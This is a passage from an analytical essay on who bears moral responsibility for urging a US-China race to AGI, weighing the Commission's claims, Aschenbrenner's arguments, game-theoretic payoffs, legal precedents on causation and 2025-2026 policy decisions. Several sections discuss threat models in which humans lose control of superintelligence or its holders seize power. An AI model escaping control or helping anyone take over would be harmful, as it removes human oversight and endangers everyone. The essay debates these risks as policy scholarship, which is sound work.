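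The best-known response came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, in a comment that Lovely added to his article. Gwern summarised a podcast in which Steve Hsu, whom Gwern described as a long-standing China hawk, discussed his meetings with Chinese investors, researchers and officials. By this account, Chinese science rewards safe, incremental work, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on training one model without explicit backing from the top. The people Hsu met were content to let the Americans go first and then catch up cheaply.

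Gwern then asked what the United States would do after winning, as he also did in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*. It might reach AGI a year or two before China, but China would then know AGI was possible and hurry to build its own. Gwern saw no plan for using that lead. He thought the scientists of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programme.

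The 29 per cent threshold assumed that an early warning would save the United States the whole 10. If a short lead with no plan would save only 5, the threshold rises to 4/9, or 44 per cent. A case for racing therefore needs evidence of both what winning would achieve and what the rival is doing, and the Commission's recommendation to Congress included no evidence of either.

Phib, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with the recommendation and thought the American government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognised that AGI was possible, whatever China did. But Helberg's claim about China did not seem true to Phib unless Helberg had additional evidence. A supporter of the programme could therefore have argued for it without that claim.

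### Altman's claim to officials

In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly claimed that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", which was a more specific claim than Helberg's. A person can infer from speeches and budgets that a country is racing, but needs a source to say that it has launched a particular secret programme. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), relying on *The New Yorker*, says that American intelligence agencies found no evidence that the programme existed.

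Altman made the claim to intelligence officials, which counts somewhat in his favour because they could investigate it, and a wrong tip would take up only some of their working hours. He would have done nothing wrong if he had passed on a rumour and called it one. But he reportedly stated the claim as fact and asked for billions of dollars for his own company. The request raises a question about his motive. It also meant he needed stronger evidence, because a false alarm could then have cost billions.

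The officials asked whether the claim was true before acting on it, so they seem to have done what the duty requires of an audience. Readers of the Reuters story had no similar way to check what Helberg said.

### The missile gap

Lovely compared the Commission's claims with the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in nuclear missiles in the late 1950s. He noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had just told a Washington think tank that the United States faced a "compute gap". In Lovely's brief account, officials and hawkish politicians claimed that the Soviets had more missiles, and the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency, but the Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. A fuller account is more favorable to some of the people who raised the alarm.

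In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later a panel of advisers, first led by H. Rowan Gaither, gave President Eisenhower a secret report. The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch a missile attack that American bombers would have almost no defence against. It proposed raising the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1962 at the latest.

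That estimate was of what Soviet factories could produce if Soviet leaders gave the order, and the agencies had little information about whether the leaders had given it. Politicians and columnists tended to repeat the numbers without the condition. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The Gaither panel's conduct was fairly defensible. Its members had seen a missile test and a satellite launch, they wrote "might", and they reported in secret to a president who had other information and could discount their advice, as Eisenhower largely did. They also have some excuse because Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy is harder to excuse, although when he first took up the issue he had not seen the secret U-2 spy plane photographs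 on which Eisenhower's doubts partly rested. Officials briefed him during the 1960 campaign, but accounts differ on how clearly they told him that the gap was doubtful. Anyone who knew of the new estimate of September 1961 and still warned of a gap had no excuse.

The false alarm had lasting effects. The Kennedy administration planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles and kept building after it knew there was no missile gap. The Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s, and historians disagree about how much of this was a response to the American buildup.

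Critics of the race like this story because the alarm was false, but estimates of a rival have also been too reassuring. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month. A rule against warning on incomplete evidence would have prevented the false alarm but made an underestimate like the CIA's more likely.

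The Commission had less evidence in 2024 than Gaither's panel had in 1957. China had not tested anything comparable to a Soviet missile, and its leaders were not boasting that they would soon have AGI. A mistake by the Commission was also less likely to be corrected quickly, because satellites can photograph missile launchers but not a government's intention to build AGI. A mistaken belief about that intention could last much longer than four years.

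### When ignorance is an excuse

Helberg and his colleagues may have sincerely believed that China was racing. Holly Smith's example of the doctor who had not read his medical journal suggests judging a sincere mistake by whether an earlier failure led to it. She called such a failure a "benighting act", meaning one that leaves a person ignorant later, when it matters. On this view, the Commission's responsibility depends on whether it committed one.

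Philosophers disagree about how much this requires. Gideon Rosen argued in "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004) that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they earlier knew they ought to find out more and chose not to. Such choices are rare and hard to prove, so on his view we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame. Nobody has shown that Helberg made such a choice. William FitzPatrick replied in "Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance" (2008) that this view excuses too many people. He argued that someone who never thinks of checking because of arrogance, laziness or a habit of dismissing other views can also be to blame, if we could reasonably have expected better given their abilities and opportunities.

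FitzPatrick's standard seems better for public officials, since Rosen's would excuse an official who never wondered whether he was right. Under FitzPatrick's standard, the Commission's opportunities to check its claim count against it. Helberg co-chaired its February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, where testimony from CSET, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, described the investors and institutions behind China's commercial AI. Helberg could have asked any specialist there whether Beijing was trying to reach AGI first.

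The USCC wrote that the chapter drew on that hearing, consultations with experts and open sources, which weakens the commissioners' best excuse, that they relied on secret intelligence. If they had classified grounds in 2024, they could have told Congress so without revealing them. The USCC had a way to refer Congress to secret material, since it attached a classified annex to its report a year later.

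An advocate who was sincerely mistaken about a rival has an excuse if he looked for evidence in proportion to what he was asking for, reported how strong that evidence was, and was willing to correct himself. Gaither's panel came close to meeting this standard. The Commission's published work suggests that it was careless on the point that mattered most, although its members could still rebut that by showing what inquiries they made.

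### The same standard for critics

People who deny that there is a race are also making claims about a rival, and their mistakes can do just as much harm. With the original values of 10 and 4 for the two harms, an adviser who tells Congress that no warning is needed should be more than 71 per cent confident that China is not racing. Under Williamson's rule, an adviser who says flatly that there is no race should know it, which is difficult when a government can keep secrets.

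Lovely meets this standard in his main argument. He wrote that he was not asserting that China was "definitively NOT rushing to build AGI", only that the report had failed to show that it was, which anyone can check by reading the report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement that China "does not appear to be racing" is also properly hedged. His title, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", and Transformer's suggestion that American leaders have projected "their own fears and dreams of AGI" onto China are not. The evidence better supports calling a Chinese race to AGI unproven than calling it fiction.

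Gwern's comment is the clearest failure. He summarised what Hsu had learned by writing, "There is no race". But *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a rather different account, apparently in Hsu's own words. Hsu's contacts were quietly confident that China would not "fall way behind in the race for AGI", and he described national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and supply the power. Both accounts deny that China was in a panic, but Gwern's also implies that it was hardly trying.

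Lovely therefore ended an audit of unsupported claims by reprinting a claim that went beyond its source. The comment linked to the podcast transcript, though, so readers could check the claim against it.

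## When urging a race could be justified

An advocate who was careless about China could still have given the United States good advice. Someone might believe that AGI was coming soon, that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, and that a democracy should therefore build it first. A person with those beliefs might urge a race whether or not China had begun one. If that reasoning was sound, the advocates have a justification in Austin's sense, because they were right to urge a race.

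### The case for a lead

Aschenbrenner made the argument most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It has four premises:

1. Superintelligence is probably only a few years away.
2. The country that leads in it will have decisive military power.
3. An authoritarian state with that power could make its rule permanent.
4. A country with a healthy lead can spend part of it on safety.

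He concluded that the United States must win. Amodei's entente strategy has similar premises. Amodei wanted the democracies to have "robust military superiority", and *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that his offer to share the benefits of AI would also give them economic leverage. He hoped that even their adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

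The premise about timing is the least disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many now expect AGI within a decade. Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 was early by these standards. But the possibility of AGI in the 2030s gives a government nearly as much reason to prepare, though with less urgency.

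### What the leader would gain

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive military advantage was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. He expected the leading country to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, for instance with swarms of tiny drones.

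Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any country could get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. In their example, a country at level 30 of AI progress might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only the top level would keep out a determined state.

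Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also objects that even a country with a large military advantage would be limited in how far it could turn force into political results. The Gulf War is a good example of this too, since Saddam Hussein lost his army's best equipment in 1991 but stayed in power for another 12 years.

An advocate of racing can reply that self-improving AI might give one country a lead faster than spying could erase it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people would be most likely to lose control of AI under those conditions, and if they did, no country would have the advantage.

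Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, by contrast accept the premise that superintelligence would give decisive power. They argue that if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger in only three situations. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no rival to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any margin for safety.

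This is the best objection to Aschenbrenner's argument because it uses his own premise. The objection may overstate how readily states attack, since American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s and decided against it. But they did not expect a Chinese bomb to disarm the United States, so the precedent is only partly reassuring.

### Who would hold the power

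Aschenbrenner feared an authoritarian winner because a dictator with superintelligence could watch every citizen and command robotic police who never disobeyed, which would end coups and revolutions. This fear does not depend on believing that Americans are virtuous. He said he valued democracy because he did not know what the right values were, and free societies can correct their mistakes. To justify his distrust of the Chinese Communist Party, he cited its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong.

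But he also wrote that it would be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power", and "anyone" includes Americans. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled an American superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or a part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier. A race increases the risk because the builders would have to work fast and in secret, with little oversight from Congress or the public. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in a summary of his series that "no startup can handle superintelligence", but the government project he expected would put the power close to people who already command an army.

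*Current Affairs* objects that Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies is too simple, given who commands the American armed forces. Amodei himself wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI brings.

Courts, elections and a free press make lasting tyranny less likely in the United States than in China, but they might not withstand superintelligence. That possibility narrows the difference between an American and a Chinese victory, and a smaller difference justifies taking less risk to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing might serve one country's interests without being morally right. To justify it morally, an advocate would have to argue that an American victory would be much better for the world, including for people who live in neither country.

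### Whether the winner would slow down

The fourth premise makes racing look compatible with caution. Aschenbrenner thought the United States might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself. A country with a two-year lead could do this, but one with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all".

He was right that a lead creates the option of slowing down, but someone would still have to choose to do it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A government that had spent years telling voters it must win might also find it hard to explain why it was choosing to slow down.

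Racing also leaves less time for safety research before any pause begins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a race that makes AI development twice as fast. Researchers would then have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more powerful ones replaced them. Much of their work is testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping. Advocates reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and may get help from them. That is a reason to build such systems eventually, and perhaps to give safety researchers early access, but not to replace each one quickly.

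In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy would damage American security whatever one thinks of China, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Lowering safety standards to adopt AI faster could also put the United States at a military disadvantage, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), because adversaries could exploit flaws in the systems its defences rely on.

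### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asked what the winner would do and listed some possibilities. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, seek United Nations approval to bomb them, license its AGI to China, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth and wait for China to catch up. He did not consider it a serious answer to say that the AGI would come up with a plan, since that plan might well be one that people had already refused to carry out.

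Aschenbrenner proposes a deal in which China would accept limits on dangerous technology in return for noninterference and a share of AI's peaceful benefits. Amodei proposes much the same bargain. He hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' position at the end of the Cold War.

It would be hard to get China to believe the promise. If the winner had complete dominance, nothing could force it to keep its word. An eternal 1991 may also not sound like noninterference to a Chinese official, because the Soviet Union collapsed that year. Gwern also asked who would carry out the plan. A future president would decide whether to offer the generous settlement an essayist had designed, so an advocate who uses that settlement to justify racing needs some reason to think the president would offer it.

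### If the United States held back

The advocates' strongest reply to all these objections is that American restraint would give the lead to someone less careful. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race but accept that people who are "prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reply succeeds. Suppose the United States is 90 per cent confident that it can control superintelligence, so building it carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If the United States stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate everyone, which the United States considers just as bad. Going ahead is then the smaller risk.

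The example leaves out war. If going ahead also had a 12 per cent chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, the combined risk would be about 21 per cent, and stopping would be slightly safer. The example also treats China's 20 per cent as fixed. If an agreement with inspections reduced that figure to 5 per cent, stopping would be safer even without any danger of war.

Aschenbrenner expected any such agreement to be unstable, unlike the arms control of the 1980s, when each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons and had little to gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman reply that if building superintelligence is as dangerous as they say, a country has no reason to cheat unless it expects others to. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back unless it is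 more than 89 per cent sure that its rival will race. In the earlier assurance game, the threshold was one third.

That high threshold means inspections needn't be perfect, and the largest data centres are easy to see. But this reasoning depends on both governments believing in the danger, and Katzke and Futerman admit that better algorithms could let countries build superintelligence with equipment that is harder to spot. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

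Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs support restraint less strongly than their conclusion does. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and adjust it for the dangers of a race and the doubts about decisive power. In the adjusted game, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

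Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that China would race if the United States did. Racing is then worth 1.2 to the United States, and holding back is worth more as long as the chance of China racing anyway is below 60 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. An advocate with good evidence that the rival would race regardless would have a much better case, which is another reason the Commission's lack of evidence matters.

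A country can take some precautions without losing any of its lead. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to the alignment problem in the same way, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

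### The duty to warn

Some advocates would say they had to speak up, because a person who sees a danger must warn those it threatens. The law sometimes recognises such a duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, which may include warning her.

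The usual historical precedent is Winston Churchill's campaign for British rearmament. In November 1934 he told the House of Commons that Germany's air force would equal Britain's within about a year. Stanley Baldwin, soon to be prime minister again, disputed this, but in May 1935 he admitted that his own estimate of German growth was completely wrong. Churchill exaggerated some of the danger. He thought a week or ten days of intensive bombing could kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 people in London, whereas the eight-month Blitz killed about 43,000 in the whole country. But he was right that Germany was rearming and Britain needed to respond.

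Churchill's opponents had a precedent too. Sir Edward Grey, foreign secretary in 1914, wrote afterwards that great armaments lead inevitably to war. Robert Jervis contrasted these two lessons in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Arming can deter a state that wants conquest, but it can provoke one that is mainly afraid. Churchill's advice was good because Hitler wanted conquest and there was growing evidence of German rearmament, including Germany's announcement of its air force in March 1935. The public record in 2024 contained no comparable evidence about China and AGI. AGI might also escape human control, a risk that fighter planes did not pose.

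Aschenbrenner opened his chapter with a different Churchill text, the 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", which imagines a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a town. Churchill concluded there that only the League of Nations could bring safety, a position much closer to the treaty Aschenbrenner dismissed than to a race.

A duty to warn does not by itself justify urging a race. A therapist must alert a patient's intended victim but needn't advise her to attack the patient first. A person who fears a Chinese AGI programme may have a duty to say so and to be honest about how likely the danger is, but urging a crash programme in response requires a separate argument that it would help. The duty also covers every serious danger the person sees. Aschenbrenner met this part of the duty by warning about losing control of AI as well as about China.

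Warnings can also do harm. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's talk of national security helps create the dangerous world he claims to describe. This is a reason to word warnings carefully and to mention what might calm the rival as well as what might alarm the audience. If the danger were real, however, the objection would be a poor reason to stay silent.

### Justified, excused, or justified at the time

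Suppose a man breaks down his neighbour's door because he thinks the house is on fire. If there is a fire, he is justified. If the smoke came from a smoke machine and would have fooled anyone, he is justified on his evidence, though nobody needed rescuing. If he smelled a barbecue and panicked because his own house had burned down the year before, he was wrong to break the door, but we might excuse him.

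An advocate deserves no blame for urging a race if it was the best course on the facts. The same is true if it was the best course only on the evidence available in 2024, even if the race ends badly, though the advocate remains causally responsible for his or her contribution. An advocate whose advice was bad by the standards of the time may still have an excuse. False information from a trusted official might excuse the advice entirely, while haste or fear would usually only reduce the blame.

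If secret Chinese files later showed that a race was necessary, an advocate who had urged one without good reasons would have been right by luck and could not claim credit for having had good reasons. In a similar case, *R v Dadson* (1850), an English constable shot an escaping wood thief. The law allowed constables to shoot escaping felons, and the thief's earlier convictions made him a felon, but Dadson didn't know about those convictions, and the court upheld his conviction for the shooting.

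Given the evidence available in June 2024, Aschenbrenner could reasonably argue for keeping an American lead, provided the government used it for safety. He gave reasons for each premise and told readers about the dangers. His stronger claim, that the United States must win a race to superintelligence, was not justified even then, because he had no good answer to the danger of a preventive attack and was too confident that the winner would slow down. His openness about the risks reduces his blame but doesn't make his advice good.

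The Commission has a weaker defence than Aschenbrenner. Its members may privately have held all of his premises, but their recommendation did not state them, so Congress could not judge whether those premises justified an AGI programme. The commissioners also did not ask for the safety margin that made his version defensible.

### Export controls and security

Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage over China. They describe the latter as the dominant aim in American politics. Someone can therefore reject the crash programme to build superintelligence and still support some of the advocates' narrower requests.

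Protecting AI laboratories from theft is the easiest measure to justify. It would help against a racing China, and even if China weren't racing, it would keep dangerous models away from terrorists and North Korea. Even a country that wanted a moratorium would have reason to protect its existing models. The main drawback is secrecy, which makes public oversight harder. Security also complicates a crash programme because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, China may keep up if it can steal an American superintelligence, but has more reason to attack if it can't. Good security is therefore safest when the United States is not also announcing a plan to dominate other countries.

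Export controls on chips are harder to judge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a racing country has two priorities, slowing down its competitors and not slowing down itself. Someone who urges both is a race advocate, even without mentioning a Manhattan Project. But a person may instead want controls to give American laboratories time for caution, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a larger lead does allow more safety. Even then, the controls can alarm Beijing and, as Chan warned, encourage it to make its own chips. Unlike building AGI, though, imposing controls is a step that a government can reverse if it finds that it misjudged its rival.

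In a 1991 paper on decision theory, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor in a similar position, who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first will relieve it but not completely cure it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first, although she knows it isn't the best of the three. An adviser in 2024 who didn't know whether China would race, or whether anyone could control the result, had a similar reason to recommend better security and carefully limited export controls, and not to recommend the crash programme until the evidence improved.

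## Policy decisions between the advocacy and the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the USCC had no power to spend public money or change regulations. Those decisions belonged to presidents, cabinet secretaries and members of Congress, who were free to ignore anyone who urged them to race. An advocate accused of starting a race can therefore argue that these officials made their own choices and should answer for them.

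### When someone else's choice breaks the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this defence its classic form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die out when a second man, acting on his own, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the second man caused the fire, even though it would not have started without the cigarette. A free, deliberate and informed act by someone who intends the harm normally breaks the causal chain from an earlier act.

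But we would judge the man with the cigarette quite differently if he had talked the other man into pouring the petrol. Hart and Honoré treated persuading and advising as a separate relation, in which one person gives another a reason to act. The relation holds when the second person understands what the first has said, acts partly because of it, and makes up his mind only after hearing it. The second person still acts freely and is responsible for what he does, but the person who persuaded him is responsible too.

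English criminal law takes a similar view. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, cites an 1861 statute that makes anyone who helps with, counsels or procures a serious crime liable to the same punishment as the person who commits it. Kaiserman wants to abandon the doctrine of accomplice liability, and urging a race is not a crime. Still, the statute shows that accomplices have gained little by arguing that someone else chose to commit the crime.

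Whether the act was informed also matters. A senator who votes for an AGI programme because a commissioner told him that China was racing has not made a fully informed choice if the claim was false. The commissioner is then more closely connected to the vote than an honest and careful adviser would be. The connection is looser if the senator could easily have checked the claim, as the intelligence officials checked Sam Altman's claim about a Chinese programme.

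Advocates might also be responsible for decisions they could foresee but did not urge. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), seven young offenders escaped at night from an island where they were working, while their supervisors were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, although the boys had acted freely. Lord Reid thought it could be liable only if the boys' act had been very likely, not merely foreseeable.

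Two free decisions lie between the USCC's recommendation and a race with China. Congress would have to establish the programme, and Beijing would have to respond with one of its own. The commissioners can't use Congress's decision as a defence, because they asked for it. Beijing's decision gives them a better defence, because they did not want China to speed up. Their own chapter gave them grounds to expect alarm in Beijing, but nobody has shown that a Chinese crash programme was very likely to follow.

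### Ignored, followed or used as cover

Suppose a consultant carelessly advises a town council to close a fire station. If the council keeps it open, the consultant is responsible for the bad advice and for the risk that the council would follow it, but not for any house that burns down. If the council follows the advice and a house burns down because the nearest fire engine is too far away, the consultant shares responsibility for the closure and for the fire.

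Now suppose the council had already decided to close the station to save money, and only wanted a report to show to angry residents. The consultant didn't persuade the council, but the report may have made the closure easier to defend. A consultant who knew the council wanted the report for this purpose is responsible for that help.

The Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *R v Calhaem* (1985). A woman had hired a man to kill a rival. He testified that he had decided not to do it, but then went berserk and killed the victim. The court upheld the woman's murder conviction because "counselling" a crime does not require proof that the advice caused it. The ruling seems right about blame for urging a killing. It suggests that an adviser is also to blame for advice that officials cite but did not need. But the adviser's responsibility for the result should depend on whether the advice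 helped.

Officials can also follow only part of an adviser's recommendation. In the 1570s an English court tried John Saunders, who had wanted to poison his wife. On Archer's advice, he gave her a poisoned apple, but she passed it to their small daughter, and Saunders let the child eat it. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not hold Archer responsible for the child's death, which he had not advised. Similarly, if a government built the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted but used none of it to pause for safety work, he would be less responsible for the result than someone who had urged that course. He would still be partly responsible, since he could foresee that politicians would like the lead better than the pause.

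### The chip controls of October 2022

The strongest link between advocacy and policy is one of the oldest. In 2021 Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, and to join the Netherlands and Japan in denying China the most advanced manufacturing equipment. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of that equipment and the most powerful AI chips.

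Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking at a Washington conference hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue his commission's work. Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

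Sullivan and his colleagues knew the commission's arguments, and one of them, Jason Matheny, had helped write its report as a commissioner. Matheny joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security and left a few months before the rules came out. The commission's members therefore cannot attribute the decision to issue the rules entirely to others.

The rules went further than the commission had requested, and the Commerce Department justified them by citing Chinese weapons and human rights abuses, not AGI. They also came too early for any of the 2024 texts to have influenced them. Schmidt and his fellow commissioners still share responsibility for this policy, but they are to blame only if the controls were a mistake, and there is a reasonable case that the controls were not.

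### A Manhattan Project in name

Congress does not seem to have enacted or funded the AGI programme that the USCC recommended. The closest it came was a provision in the annual defence act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and propose policy.

The Commission's comparison appeared in an executive order on 24 November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He justified it by citing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. The order could be read as adopting the advice in the Commission's report of a year earlier.

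The idea for the order more likely came from inside the government than from the Commission. Trump told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data on one platform, and to use AI to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. He did not tell it to build AGI. The department had proposed a similar programme in July 2024, four months before the Commission reported, and two senators had introduced a bill to fund it with about $12 billion over five years. The Commission may have helped to popularise the name, but the Manhattan Project was already a common comparison for large scientific programmes.

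### The Action Plan and officials who doubted AGI

Trump ordered the Action Plan on 23 January 2025, two days after Alexandr Wang's advertisement about the "AI war". Staff had probably drafted the order before the advertisement appeared, so the advertisement is unlikely to have prompted it. The administration then invited public comments and received more than 10,000. OpenAI and other companies cited competition with China to argue for lighter regulation. Three officials signed the plan's introduction that July: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

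The plan opens by describing a race for global dominance, as advocates had since 2017, and includes several measures that companies had requested. This is a substantial link to race advocacy in general, but the plan's link to the essays and reports about AGI is much weaker. The plan does not set a goal of building AGI, and within weeks of its publication Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

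These remarks matter because an adviser has persuaded an official only if the official acts partly for the adviser's reasons. An official who doubts that superintelligence is close may have borrowed the word "race" from Aschenbrenner, but has not accepted his argument. Krishnan described winning mainly in terms of market share, which is closer to ordinary trade policy.

Not everyone in the government shared Sacks and Krishnan's views. Vice President Vance had read "AI 2027", and officials became much more worried about powerful AI in 2026.

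### The order Trump postponed on 21 May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Claude Mythos because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) describes an urgent meeting at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the heads of Wall Street banks about the model. Officials drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily let the government examine their most powerful models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives beside him.

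He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which relies on reporting by Semafor, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had telephoned Trump since the previous night. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. If that account is right, the case meets all of Hart and Honoré's conditions for persuasion, because Trump heard the argument, changed his mind afterwards, and gave much the same reason in public.

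Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives a more mundane explanation. Some of its anonymous sources said several chief executives couldn't attend. But if attendance had been the only problem, the White House could have rescheduled the signing without changing the text.

Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, 12 days later than planned and without a ceremony. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Tech Times describes this as a compromise between national security officials, who wanted 90 days, and executives, who wanted about two weeks. The White House never published the draft, as CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* notes, so nobody outside the government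 can compare the two versions in full.

Under the order, the testing scheme cannot be read as a licence requirement for new models. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* quotes a White House post saying that officials were "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But the scheme was already voluntary in May. The race argument apparently delayed the policy by 12 days and cut the government's review period by two-thirds, but did not stop the policy.

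The callers, whose companies or industry stood to gain from a shorter review, may have used the argument about China as a pretext. OpenAI faced the same Chinese rivals as Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies but supported the original order, so competition with China did not force anyone to oppose it. Trump could still have believed the argument and acted on it, and the callers would be more responsible for his decision if they didn't believe what they told him.

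In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She fears that the demand to "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. Trump's decision in May supports her concern, because he gave the lead as his reason for avoiding a precaution, whereas Aschenbrenner had planned to use the lead to make room for precautions.

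The three callers thus have the strongest link to the postponement. The USCC and Aschenbrenner never asked anyone to block a safety review. At most, they may have helped make an argument about China sound familiar to a president, though no one has measured that effect.

Oversight also grew later in the year, again by voluntary means. In September, Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed an accord on safety controls. In December they met officials to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company was to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

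### Chips for China

Race advocates do not seem to control American policy, since the government has allowed China to buy better chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 there in return for a quarter of the revenue. The following month Dario Amodei, one of the most prominent advocates of an American lead, compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His entente strategy depended on denying chips to adversaries, and he had lost the argument over the measure he cared most about.

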